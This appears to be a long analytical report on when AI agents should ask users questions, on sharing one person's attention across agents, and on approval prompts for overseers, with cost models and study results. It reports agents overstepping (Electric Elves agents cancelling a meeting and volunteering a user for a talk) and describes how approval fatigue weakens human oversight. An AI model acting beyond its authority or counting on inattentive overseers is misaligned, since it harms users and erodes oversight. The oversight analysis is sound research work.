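The 80 questions separating the third row from the top row added 2.3 points. The 62 questions separating the bottom two rows added 6.6 points, nearly four times as much per question. A moderate limit can therefore remove mostly weak questions, while a stricter one starts to remove useful ones too.

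### An interruption budget

An interruption budget is a cap on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6. The 382 tasks involved customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and buying products for people in an online store. Simulated customers revealed details only when asked.

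The agent's instructions state how many questions it may ask, and separate software enforces the limit. Once the agent reaches the limit, the software blocks further questions and sends it an instruction to proceed with what it knows. Questions that the company's rules require, such as checks of a customer's identity, don't count toward the limit. A language model classifies messages as optional or not, and its classifications matched those of human annotators in 91 of 100 test cases.

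The budget applies to messages, so agents can put several questions in one. With a budget of one, 64% of their optional messages contained more than one question, compared with 52% when they could ask freely. Pu and colleagues treat compound questions as a fault, but combining questions also spares the person a second interruption.

### What each question costs

Zhang and colleagues also measure attention in a way that distinguishes good questions from bad ones. Every optional message costs one unit, with surcharges if it is hard to read or not worth asking:

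Attention cost = sum over all questions of [1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)]

A language model assigns the readability score r, from 0 to 20, and the value score v, from 0 to 10, so each message counts as between one and three units. A question gets a high value score only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the person can supply it.

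Suppose an agent asks the traveller two questions, and the judge gives them these scores:

| Question | Readability | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Land at 3 p.m. for $300 or at 9 a.m. for $420?" | 18 | 9 | 1 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 1.20 |
| "To finalise itinerary parameters, please reconfirm your name, home airport and loyalty number." | 11 | 2 | 1 + 0.45 + 0.80 = 2.25 |

The second message has nearly twice the interruption cost, mainly because the agent could have found the answers in the traveller's profile. The two messages would be equal in a simple count.

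To check the formula, two annotators read 120 pairs of conversations without seeing the scores. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. When the annotators saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgment 74% of the time, and reading effort alone matched it 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The conversations in each pair differed little in reading effort, so the study couldn't properly test the part of the formula that adds cost for it.

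The annotators were reading about other people's interruptions, and the researchers had chosen pairs with a clear difference in cost. The formula also doesn't account for timing, so a designer would have to add the expected cost of interrupting at a given moment.

### Five policies compared

Zhang and colleagues compared never asking with five other policies. Reward is the average task score, from 0 to 100, and the budget rows average the results for one, two and three questions.

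| Policy | Optional questions per task | Attention cost | Reward | Average value of questions (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 35.4 | – |
| Ask freely | 2.8 | 4.4 | 49.4 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 2.4 | 3.7 | 47.0 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information rule | 2.9 | 4.6 | 47.4 | 58.6 |
| Budget | 1.4 | 2.1 | 44.7 | 69.4 |
| Budget with memory review | 1.2 | 1.8 | 43.9 | 71.7 |

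Telling agents to ask sparingly lowered attention cost by only 16%, but a budget had a much larger effect:

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The total reward makes the question budgets look better than they are, because agents that never asked already earned 35.4 points. Agents that could ask freely earned 14 points more, and agents with a budget of one question gained about half that.

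The savings also look smaller if we include the required messages. Agents sent about 3.7 of these per task, more than the optional ones. If each counts as one unit of interruption, the three budgets reduce the total by 38%, 27% and 17%. A company that wants to bother its customers less may do better to simplify its identity checks first.

How many questions to allow depends on the task. In the online store, a limit of one question preserved 93% of the benefit of asking, because a customer could state several preferences in one reply. For airline customers, the same limit preserved about 20%, though this figure is very uncertain. In a separate test on research tasks, where the user remembered clues to an obscure fact, limits of one to eight questions reduced attention cost by only 16% and lowered the score by 3 points.

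### Why the value-of-information rule saved no attention

Under Dong and colleagues' rule, a system asks only when the answer should improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The rule matched or beat its best-tuned rivals in 18 of 20 conditions, but Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of it led to slightly more questions than free asking.

Before asking a clarifying question, the agent compared up to five readings of the request. It could ask if it expected the answer to raise the probability of the most likely reading by more than about 0.27. In a sample of these checks, half of the best questions had an estimated gain of at least 0.45, and 82% passed the threshold. The check did not apply to confirmations or suggestions. In the customer-service conversations, if a question still failed the check after two revisions, the agent could send it anyway.

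The estimates were also unreliable. Among approved questions, the gain the agent predicted did not correlate with the value the judge assigned. When Zhang and colleagues closed the loopholes and raised the threshold, three GPT models asked far fewer questions but earned 3 to 4 points less than they did under a plain budget with the same attention cost. Adding the original threshold to a budget, with the loopholes still closed, lowered reward by 4.5 points.

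Dong and colleagues' tasks were better suited to this kind of calculation. In their guessing and diagnosis games, the agent had a fixed list of possible answers, asked closed questions, and knew the value of being right and the cost of asking. A customer-service agent, by contrast, has to come up with the possible interpretations itself. The adapted rule also relied on information gain, so it could favour questions whose answers wouldn't change the outcome. The results are therefore evidence against using this adapted rule in open-ended conversations, but not against weighing the value of an answer in general.

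### Reviewing questions against memory

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose which ones to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step, in which the same model checks each optional question before the person sees it. The model has a word-for-word record of the person's earlier replies, a summary of the task so far, and links to the supporting evidence. It can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it.

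With the same budget, this review lowered attention cost by another 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated 4 out of 10 or lower, but only 5% of those rated 8 or higher. Most of the saving came from asking less often. Compared with a plain budget that used the same amount of attention, the review made no detectable difference to reward.

The memory is essential. Without it, the review removed good and bad questions at similar rates, and both reward and question value were slightly worse than with a plain budget of equal cost. In the telephone company's tasks, 36% of GPT-6-Astra's questions about phone lines asked customers for a number they had already given, compared with 1% when it had a memory.

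In the online store, the review also sometimes blocked a question about which waist size the shopper wanted, because the agent treated the size as known when the product page listed several. Agents with the review discovered 23% of shoppers' unstated requirements, compared with 28% for agents with a plain budget and 31% for agents that could ask freely. Zhang and colleagues then required a specific reason for every block, such as an earlier reply that contained the answer. In a test with three GPT models, this raised the average score in the store from 40.0 to 45.2. An early trial suggested that the same rule might hurt performance in the shop's customer-service tasks, so it may need adjusting for each kind of work.

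These results depend on how much information the simulated customers volunteer. With a limit of one question, the review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by about 12 points when customers revealed only what they were asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody knows which version is closer to real customers.

### How much a user would pay to avoid a question

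Whether a budget is worthwhile depends on how much reward a person would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. Zhang and colleagues call this price λ and subtract it from the reward:

Utility = reward − λ × attention cost

The table applies this to the average results for the eight models, with the best policy in bold.

| Price of one unit | Never ask | One question | Two questions | Three questions | Ask freely |
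|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 43.8 | **45.0** |
| 2 points | 35.4 | 39.9 | **41.1** | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| 3 points | 35.4 | 38.7 | **39.0** | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| 5 points | 35.4 | **36.3** | 34.8 | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| 8 points | **35.4** | 32.8 | 28.4 | 23.9 | 14.0 |

Letting the agent ask freely is best when the penalty for each question is at most about 1.7 points. Above that, a limit of two questions is best up to about 3.3 points, and a limit of one is best up to about 5.8. At higher penalties, the agent shouldn't ask at all.

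These prices are easier to judge in money. Suppose a question takes half a minute of a person's time, worth 50 cents, and counts as the typical 1.6 units. If completing the task is worth $200, 50 cents is a quarter of a percentage point of that value, and the agent should ask freely. If the task is worth $10, the price is about 3.2 points per unit, which favours a budget of two questions. If it is worth $5, the price is about 6.4 points per unit, and the agent should make its best guess.

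The best budget also depends on the model. With free asking, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points of reward per unit of attention, while the other models gained at most 3.3. On the telephone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra averaged 1.6 and gained 32. When the penalty for asking was 3 points, GPT-6-Astra did best with three questions, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Setting a separate budget for each model added less than a point of utility on average, so a shared budget is a reasonable start.

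### A procedure for long tasks

A designer can combine these findings as follows:

1. Before the agent takes any step that depends on the goal, have it state what it plans to produce. If two plausible goals would lead to different work, it should ask then, and include any other important questions it already has in the same message.
2. Have the agent look up whatever it can in files, calendars and earlier messages. A list of available options doesn't reveal which one the person wants, so the agent shouldn't treat it as an answer.
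3. Save every reply word for word, and check each new question against these replies before sending it.
4. When a gap appears during the work, have the agent ask before the next step that depends on it. Meanwhile, it can continue with steps that don't. With a budget of two or more, it should keep one question for such gaps.
5. Set the budget by trying several limits on a sample of real tasks, including zero and no limit. Compare the results using a price that the user or their employer finds reasonable, and repeat the test when the model changes.
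6. Leave required approvals out of the budget. When the optional questions run out, the agent should make a reversible choice where it can and tell the person what it assumed.

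## Sharing one person's attention among several agents

An interruption budget limits how many questions one agent asks, but ten agents with a budget of two questions each can still send the same person twenty. While the person answers one agent, the others have to wait. An agent that could find a missing detail with some effort may do more good by searching for it, because the person is then free to answer a question that can't be resolved by searching.

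### Waiting agents at Anthropic

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees ran interactively logged six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study itself. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. These totals count every subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task) separately, so an agent with five helpers can log five hours in a single hour. They exclude waits of more than 30 minutes.

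Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that waiting for a person took up 80% of the time in Claude sessions. Anthropic employees also used more of their sessions to manage agents, for example by writing instructions for them or building dashboards to monitor them. This work rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. A program estimated these shares from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Because they are shares of sessions, they don't show how much of the working week people spent managing agents.

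Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that one person reading 250 words a minute would need 12 hours to read everything their agents write in a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, where the total exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of this, so the figures are weak evidence of how much attention agents need. But with this much text, people have to choose what to look at, and agents give them little help. One engineer quoted in the study complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

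Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent draws no salary, so its idle time does harm only if it delays something. If an agent finishes a draft at noon and nobody needs it until five, the wait does no harm. But if customers can't pay until the agent has repaired a checkout page, any time it sits idle delays sales.

Some waiting is unavoidable when agents share a person. If five agents are each idle 80% of the time, on average one is working at any moment. For no agent ever to wait, a company would need people standing by with nothing else to do. A designer should therefore try to reduce the harm from delays and the burden on the person, and can ignore idle time itself.

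### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In its opening example, two agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, are waiting for the same person. The first needs to know which time zone to use when adding up each day's sales. The second is programming a checkout and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

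In the model, each agent has one task with one missing detail. In each short period, an agent either searches existing records for the detail or continues independent work, meaning steps that don't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the person and keep searching or working while the question waits. The person is available in each period with probability a and, when available, answers at most one question. If the agent finds the detail before the person answers, it withdraws its question. A central controller makes these decisions for all the agents.

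The controller tries to minimise the sum of four costs:

| Cost | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | w | Every period in which a task is unfinished |
| Searching | c | Every search |
| Notifying the person | κ | Every question submitted, even if the agent later withdraws it |
| Answering | η | Every question the person answers |

An urgent task has a higher w. The last two rows split the interruption cost into a part the person bears when the question arrives and a part they bear only if they answer it.

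The agent doesn't know whether the detail is on record. Let p be the probability that it is, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

If the probability p that the detail is on record is 0.6, and the probability α that a search finds a recorded detail is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it fails, the probability that the detail is on record falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, so the second search succeeds with probability 0.21. If the searches keep failing, the third succeeds with probability 0.14 and the fourth with 0.08. An agent that searches until it finds the detail may never stop, because the detail may not be on record.

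### When to stop searching

Suppose an agent has finished its independent work, has asked its question, and finds that the person is away. A successful search would save the person the answer, worth η, and save the task an average wait of 1 ÷ a periods. Another search is worthwhile if:

q(k) × (η + w ÷ a) > c

If w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the bracket equals 3, so the agent should search as long as the chance of success is above 0.033. In the example, it should give up after five failures.

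Before the agent has asked, a successful search also saves the cost of notifying the person. The higher that cost, the longer the agent should search first:

| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If a notification barely disrupts the person, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. Designers can reduce the disruption by making questions appear silently in a list, where they take almost none of the person's attention until opened. Agents can then post questions early and withdraw many of them before the person sees them.

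### Why other work can make an agent ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent sometimes should not put off its question, even when it has other work to do. Suppose that w, κ and η are all 1, a search costs 0.1, the person is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the detail is on record. One search is enough to find out whether it is.

An agent with no other work that searches first pays 1.1 in the first period. Half the time the search fails, and the agent then pays 1 to notify the person, 2 for an average wait of two periods, and 1 for the answer. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10. The same kind of calculation gives the other figures:

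| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Adding a period of work raises the cost of searching first by 0.50 but the cost of asking first by only 0.25. If the person answers immediately, the agent does its remaining work while they answer and loses nothing. A search takes up a period the agent could have spent working.

In this example, asking first saves only 0.05, or about 1%, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Searching first becomes the better choice again if the cost of notifying the person is above 1.1 instead of 1. A designer who underestimates the interruption cost even slightly would get many extra questions for very little benefit.

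The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4.00 in the second row, so the agent would search first. In a wider set of single-agent cases where agents could search repeatedly, withdrawal lowered costs by 2 to 7% on average, but it also increased the expected number of answers in 19 to 40% of cases. A team that judges its agents by how few questions they ask could therefore remove a useful feature.

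### Why a ranking of agents can fail

The simplest way to run a shared queue is to give each question a score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and have the person answer the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right. In their example, three agents have only a missing detail left to settle, and the person is always available:

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that one search finds the detail |
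|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B in the queue, the total cost is 6.10 if the person answers A first and 6.135 if they answer B first. A should therefore have the higher score. Adding C makes the totals 7.65 and 7.36, so B should go first, although nothing about A or B has changed.

Only the person can settle C. If the person answers A while B searches, B's search fails 90% of the time, and C has to wait another period behind B. If the person answers B while A searches, A's search fails only 25% of the time. The second order saves C an average of 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, which is more than the 0.035 that A's urgency was worth.

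Such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 randomly generated sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%. A simple score will usually rank the right question first, but it can't determine how much the agents should search.

### Pricing one task's delay to another

Finding the best plan for many agents takes too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves small problems exactly. It calculates the lowest cost of each task if it had the person to itself, and the lowest cost of each pair of tasks if the two had to share. The difference is the price of sharing:

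Price for tasks i and j = cost when they share the person − cost of i alone − cost of j alone

Suppose three tasks need the person's answer and have delay costs of 4, 2 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. Leaving out the fixed cost of asking and answering, the tasks would cost 8, 4 and 2 if each were handled alone, or 14 in total. In each pair, the less urgent task waits two periods longer, so the three pairs add 4, 2 and 2, which brings the estimated total to 22. This estimate is exact here because the tasks finish after an average of 2, 4 and 6 periods, and 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 22. In each period, the policy picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

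Counting the delay to other agents can give an agent a reason to search for an answer itself instead of asking the person. Suppose a search costs 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time, the person is available a quarter of the time, each task's delay costs 1 per period, and an answer from the person costs 0.5. For an agent with nothing else to do, a successful search saves 0.5 plus an average wait of four periods. Searching is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than it costs. If a second agent also needs the person and can't search, success saves that agent an average of four periods too. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, which is more than it costs, so the first agent should try it.

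The estimate can go wrong when the agents have a lot of other work. The person may have time to answer any two of them before either runs out of work, but not all five. The estimate for every pair is then zero, which gives the policy no reason to start answering. Wang and colleagues fix this by breaking ties between equally good plans in favor of answering now. In their tests, removing this rule raised the policy's largest excess over the lowest possible cost from 1.9% to 15.2%.

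### Results in 864 cases

Wang and colleagues calculated exact costs for 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks and compared their policy with four alternatives. The first makes the same calculation without the prices, as if each agent had its own person. "Always ask" never searches and sends the most urgent question. "Random order" also never searches, but picks the question at random. "Search once" has each agent finish its other work, search once, and ask if the search fails.

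| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Same calculation without prices | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask | 31% | 236% |
| Search once | 43% | 138% |
| Random order | 59% | 331% |

The pairwise policy lowered costs by 18 to 31% on average compared with the three simple rules. Nearly all of this gain comes from weighing separately for each agent whether to search or ask, since the version without prices does only about 1% worse. Coordination through prices matters more with larger groups, saving 2% with four tasks and 12% with 48.

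The simple rules are also easy to improve on, because none of them adapts to the situation. The cost of "always ask" was only 6% above the lowest possible when the person was always available, but 60% above it when the person was available a quarter of the time.

In these tests, notifying the person and getting an answer had a total cost of only 0.6, while each period of delay had a cost of 0.5 to 4 per task. The results therefore apply best to urgent work, and less well when a person's concentration matters more than avoiding an hour's delay.

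### The Codex case study

In a second test, language-model agents running GPT-6.1 Sol through Codex carried out the tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been told. It picked out the current prices from a list that included outdated quotes, then calculated the total costs. A search gave the agent six documents, including drafts and superseded versions, but the binding limit might not be among them. A scripted person gave the true limit when asked. The policies controlled only when each agent searched, worked or asked.

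The table shows average costs for ten sets of four tasks in each setting.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise | Without prices | Always ask | Search once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

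The prices mattered most in the last row, where they lowered costs by an average of 11%. The agents searched 3.6 times per set and asked 3 questions instead of 4. Ten sets are too few to establish this saving, because it varied widely depending on when the person was available. When Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets in the same setting, the average saving was 9%.

The agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents without the limit. Because they made no mistakes, the test worked almost exactly like the simulation, and it doesn't show how well the policy would work with agents that misread what they find.

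### What the model assumes

Every answer and every successful search in the model is correct. In practice an agent may find an outdated record and act on it, which makes searching riskier than it is in the model. The agents also never guess, so the model leaves out the option of acting first and correcting the result later.

The controller needs the probabilities p, α and a as inputs. Wang and colleagues tested wrong values, such as half the true p, on 144 sets of four tasks. The average excess cost rose from 0.1% to at most 0.74%, though the worst single case reached 10%. When the controller's estimate of the person's availability was too low, the version without prices did slightly better.

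In the model, the person's availability in one period also doesn't affect their availability in the next. People tend to check in, answer several questions in a row and leave. Wang and colleagues note that questions should be ready when such a session starts. The model also assumes that every answer takes the same effort, whether the person has just dealt with that project or has to recall it from the day before.

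### When the person doesn't reply

In Wang and colleagues' model, the person always answers eventually. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report what happens when people don't answer. A research group at the University of Southern California used their system, Electric Elves, for more than six months. It gave each member an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped find speakers.

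An early version learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. If its user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it act on its own after five minutes, which led to new failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times.

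Scerri and colleagues replaced this fixed rule with strategies that plan several steps ahead. They write H(5)A for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the agent decide. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. A strategy's value is the expected quality of the decision minus the harm from waiting, averaged over the possible times the person might reply.

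Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1 because people are already in the room. The user replies within five minutes 60% of the time, and those replies take two minutes on average.

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide without asking | 6 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 0.6 × (10 − 2) + 0.4 × (6 − 5) = 5.2 |
| Postpone the meeting at a cost of 1, then ask | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 7.4 |

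An agent does better to guess than to ask while everyone waits, but asking is better once it has told them to come later. One large postponement also annoys people less than 50 small ones, so the agent has to plan its whole sequence of actions in advance. Scerri and colleagues let users add firm rules too, such as one that forbids an agent from ever taking a particular action by itself.

### One operator and several robots

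Robotics researchers faced the problem of sharing one person's attention before language-model agents existed. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that mostly work alone but sometimes fail and get stuck, and a small number of human operators who can help or steer them. Its method ranks the robots by a Whittle index, a score calculated from each robot's own state. The score is the penalty per period of operator time that would make helping the robot and leaving it alone equally good. The operators help the robots with the highest scores, and in simulations this came close to the best possible result.

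Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of ranking can fail for agents with questions. The two findings are compatible, since a rule can be nearly optimal on average and still be wrong in particular cases. Also, unlike the robots, the agents can search for an answer and so remove their own need for help. A team with many agents could reasonably start with a ranking and add prices later if delays turn out to be a serious problem.

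### Designing a shared queue

The agents should send their questions to one queue instead of notifying the person separately. The queue can then set priorities, which would help with the juice-box problem, because a single agent doesn't have the information to rank its request against the others. For each question, the queue needs the delay cost, the amount of other work the agent has left, and the likelihood that another search would succeed. When none of the waiting agents has other work or anything left to search, answering in order of delay cost is optimal.

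After asking a question, an agent should keep working and searching, and the queue should remove the question if the agent finds the answer. But removing a question while the person is writing a reply wastes the person's effort. Once the person opens a question, the queue should lock it and signal the agent to stop searching, as the optimal policy in the model does.

For each question, the agent also needs to set a time limit, identify any step that would allow more time for a reply, and decide what it will do if nobody replies. A coding agent might use a placeholder that is easy to change, but an agent that needs permission for a payment must keep waiting.

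The queue should group questions by project where the delay is acceptable, so the person has to recall each project only once. If two agents need the same fact, such as the company's time zone, the queue should show the question once and pass the answer to both. Wang and colleagues' model treats every missing detail as separate, so it doesn't measure what sharing answers would save.

No way of ordering the questions helps if there are too many agents. Suppose a person can answer three questions an hour alongside their other work, and each of twelve agents needs an answer every two hours. Six questions arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by three an hour. If the agents found half the answers themselves, the person could just about keep up, with no spare time for a busy morning. Wang and colleagues' model covers a fixed set of tasks with no new arrivals, so a designer can't use it to work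 out how many agents one person should run, but can watch the queue instead. If the queue is longer at the end of most days than at the start, another agent will mostly add to the wait, and may also push the person into approving requests without reading them.

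## Asking an overseer for approval

An overseer, the person responsible for checking what an agent does, gives no protection against the agent's mistakes if they approve requests without reading them. The agent usually learns nothing from an approval that it hadn't already assumed, whereas a traveller who answers a clarifying question gives it information only the traveller has. Apart from recording who authorised the action, an approval request helps only if the agent proposes something harmful and the overseer notices and refuses.

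### What a request is worth

The value of an approval request is:

Value = p × d × H − c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d is the chance that the overseer catches a harmful action, H is the harm, and c is the attention cost. An agent that is sure what the person wants may still have good reason to ask for approval, because it can be wrong.

Suppose 1 action in 500 is harmful and each request takes 10 seconds, leaving aside the time needed to get back into other work. Asking breaks even when the harm equals 10 seconds × 500 ÷ d, where d is the share of harmful actions the overseer catches. That is 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours of lost time, for an overseer who catches everything, and more for real overseers, who catch much less.

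Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from 1,053 paid professional testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

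| Harmful actions the overseer catches | Harm at which a request breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 hours |
| 17% | 8.2 hours |
| 13.6% | 10.2 hours |
| 5% | 27.8 hours |

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, which may also mean that the overseer spends less time on each request because they click yes by reflex. If a tired overseer takes 3 seconds instead of 10, the break-even harm at 5% falls back to about 8 hours, but the overseer still misses 19 in 20 harmful actions.

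The formula leaves out good actions that the overseer refuses by mistake. If the overseer refuses 1% of good actions and each refusal wastes two minutes, that adds 1.2 seconds to the average time lost per request.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. People may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

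The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Testers who had already dealt with 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may have been clicking quickly from the start. Separating the two explanations would require placing the dangerous prompt at random and checking that slow and fast readers were equally likely to reach it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the coding agent, Claude Code, and published the study to justify letting the agent run with fewer stops. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which software checks each action and the person sees far fewer prompts. In late October the company began extending this default to most Claude apps. It said in the same announcement that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code contributions. In *Auto mode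 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but wants more independent evidence for the company's security claims.

People catch more when they expect to find something. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and over about 40,000 plays the average player caught two-thirds of them. The players, commands and incentives all differed from those in Anthropic's study, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the rarity of threats alone. Vigilance also led players to refuse safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

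### What a high approval rate doesn't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but a high approval rate alone isn't enough to conclude that. If 1 action in 500 is harmful, an overseer who judged every action correctly would still approve 99.8%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests they read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan also offers more to disagree with, such as the choice of method or the order of the work, and many rejections may be requests for a different approach. Nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans, so the 39% doesn't show that people are better at catching harm in plans.

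People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them burdensome. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action.

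Even an attentive reader couldn't properly judge some of these prompts. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, but its effect depends on what the program contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere. For example, a traveller might approve an email to a hotel without knowing that the agent attached a passport scan three steps earlier. To prevent this, the prompt has to show the effect of the action, including who will receive what, and showing the traveller fewer prompts wouldn't help.

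A system shouldn't assume that past approvals show what someone wants. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that learns from such approvals to stop asking would be treating a person's inattention as permanent permission.

### What hospitals learned about overrides

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can accept the warning or override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

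One of those studies, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked at the 62 primary-care providers who most often overrode warnings about drug combinations. Of 496 randomly chosen overrides, 68% were appropriate, for instance because the provider knew enough about the patient to discount the risk. The other 32% exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The override rate alone would not have distinguished the appropriate overrides from the dangerous ones, so a company has to judge individual decisions to know how well its overseers work.

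The hospital rates don't carry over directly to agents. A doctor who overrides a warning has already thought about the prescription and knows the patient. An overseer usually sees an agent's action for the first time in the request, and may have less information about it than the agent has.

The hospital research is more useful for understanding why people stop paying attention. They may have too much to process at once or get used to a message after seeing it for months. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. But acceptance of six newly introduced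 reminders didn't decline over time, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

These results fit overload better than gradual habituation, but they compare clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Accepting a reminder also isn't always the right decision. Still, more than a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, so repeats are an obvious thing to remove. A coding agent could likewise stop asking for approval to rerun an identical command on unchanged files.

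### When asking more often catches less

If each approval request makes the overseer less likely to catch later harmful actions, the harm they miss as a result counts against asking. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day. Ten are risky, each with a 5% chance of being harmful, and 90 are routine, each with a 0.1% chance. Over 100 days, it will propose about 50 harmful risky actions and 9 harmful routine ones.

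| Agent asks about | Overseer catches | Harmful actions stopped in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions only | 17% | 8.5 |
| Everything | 10% | 5.9 |

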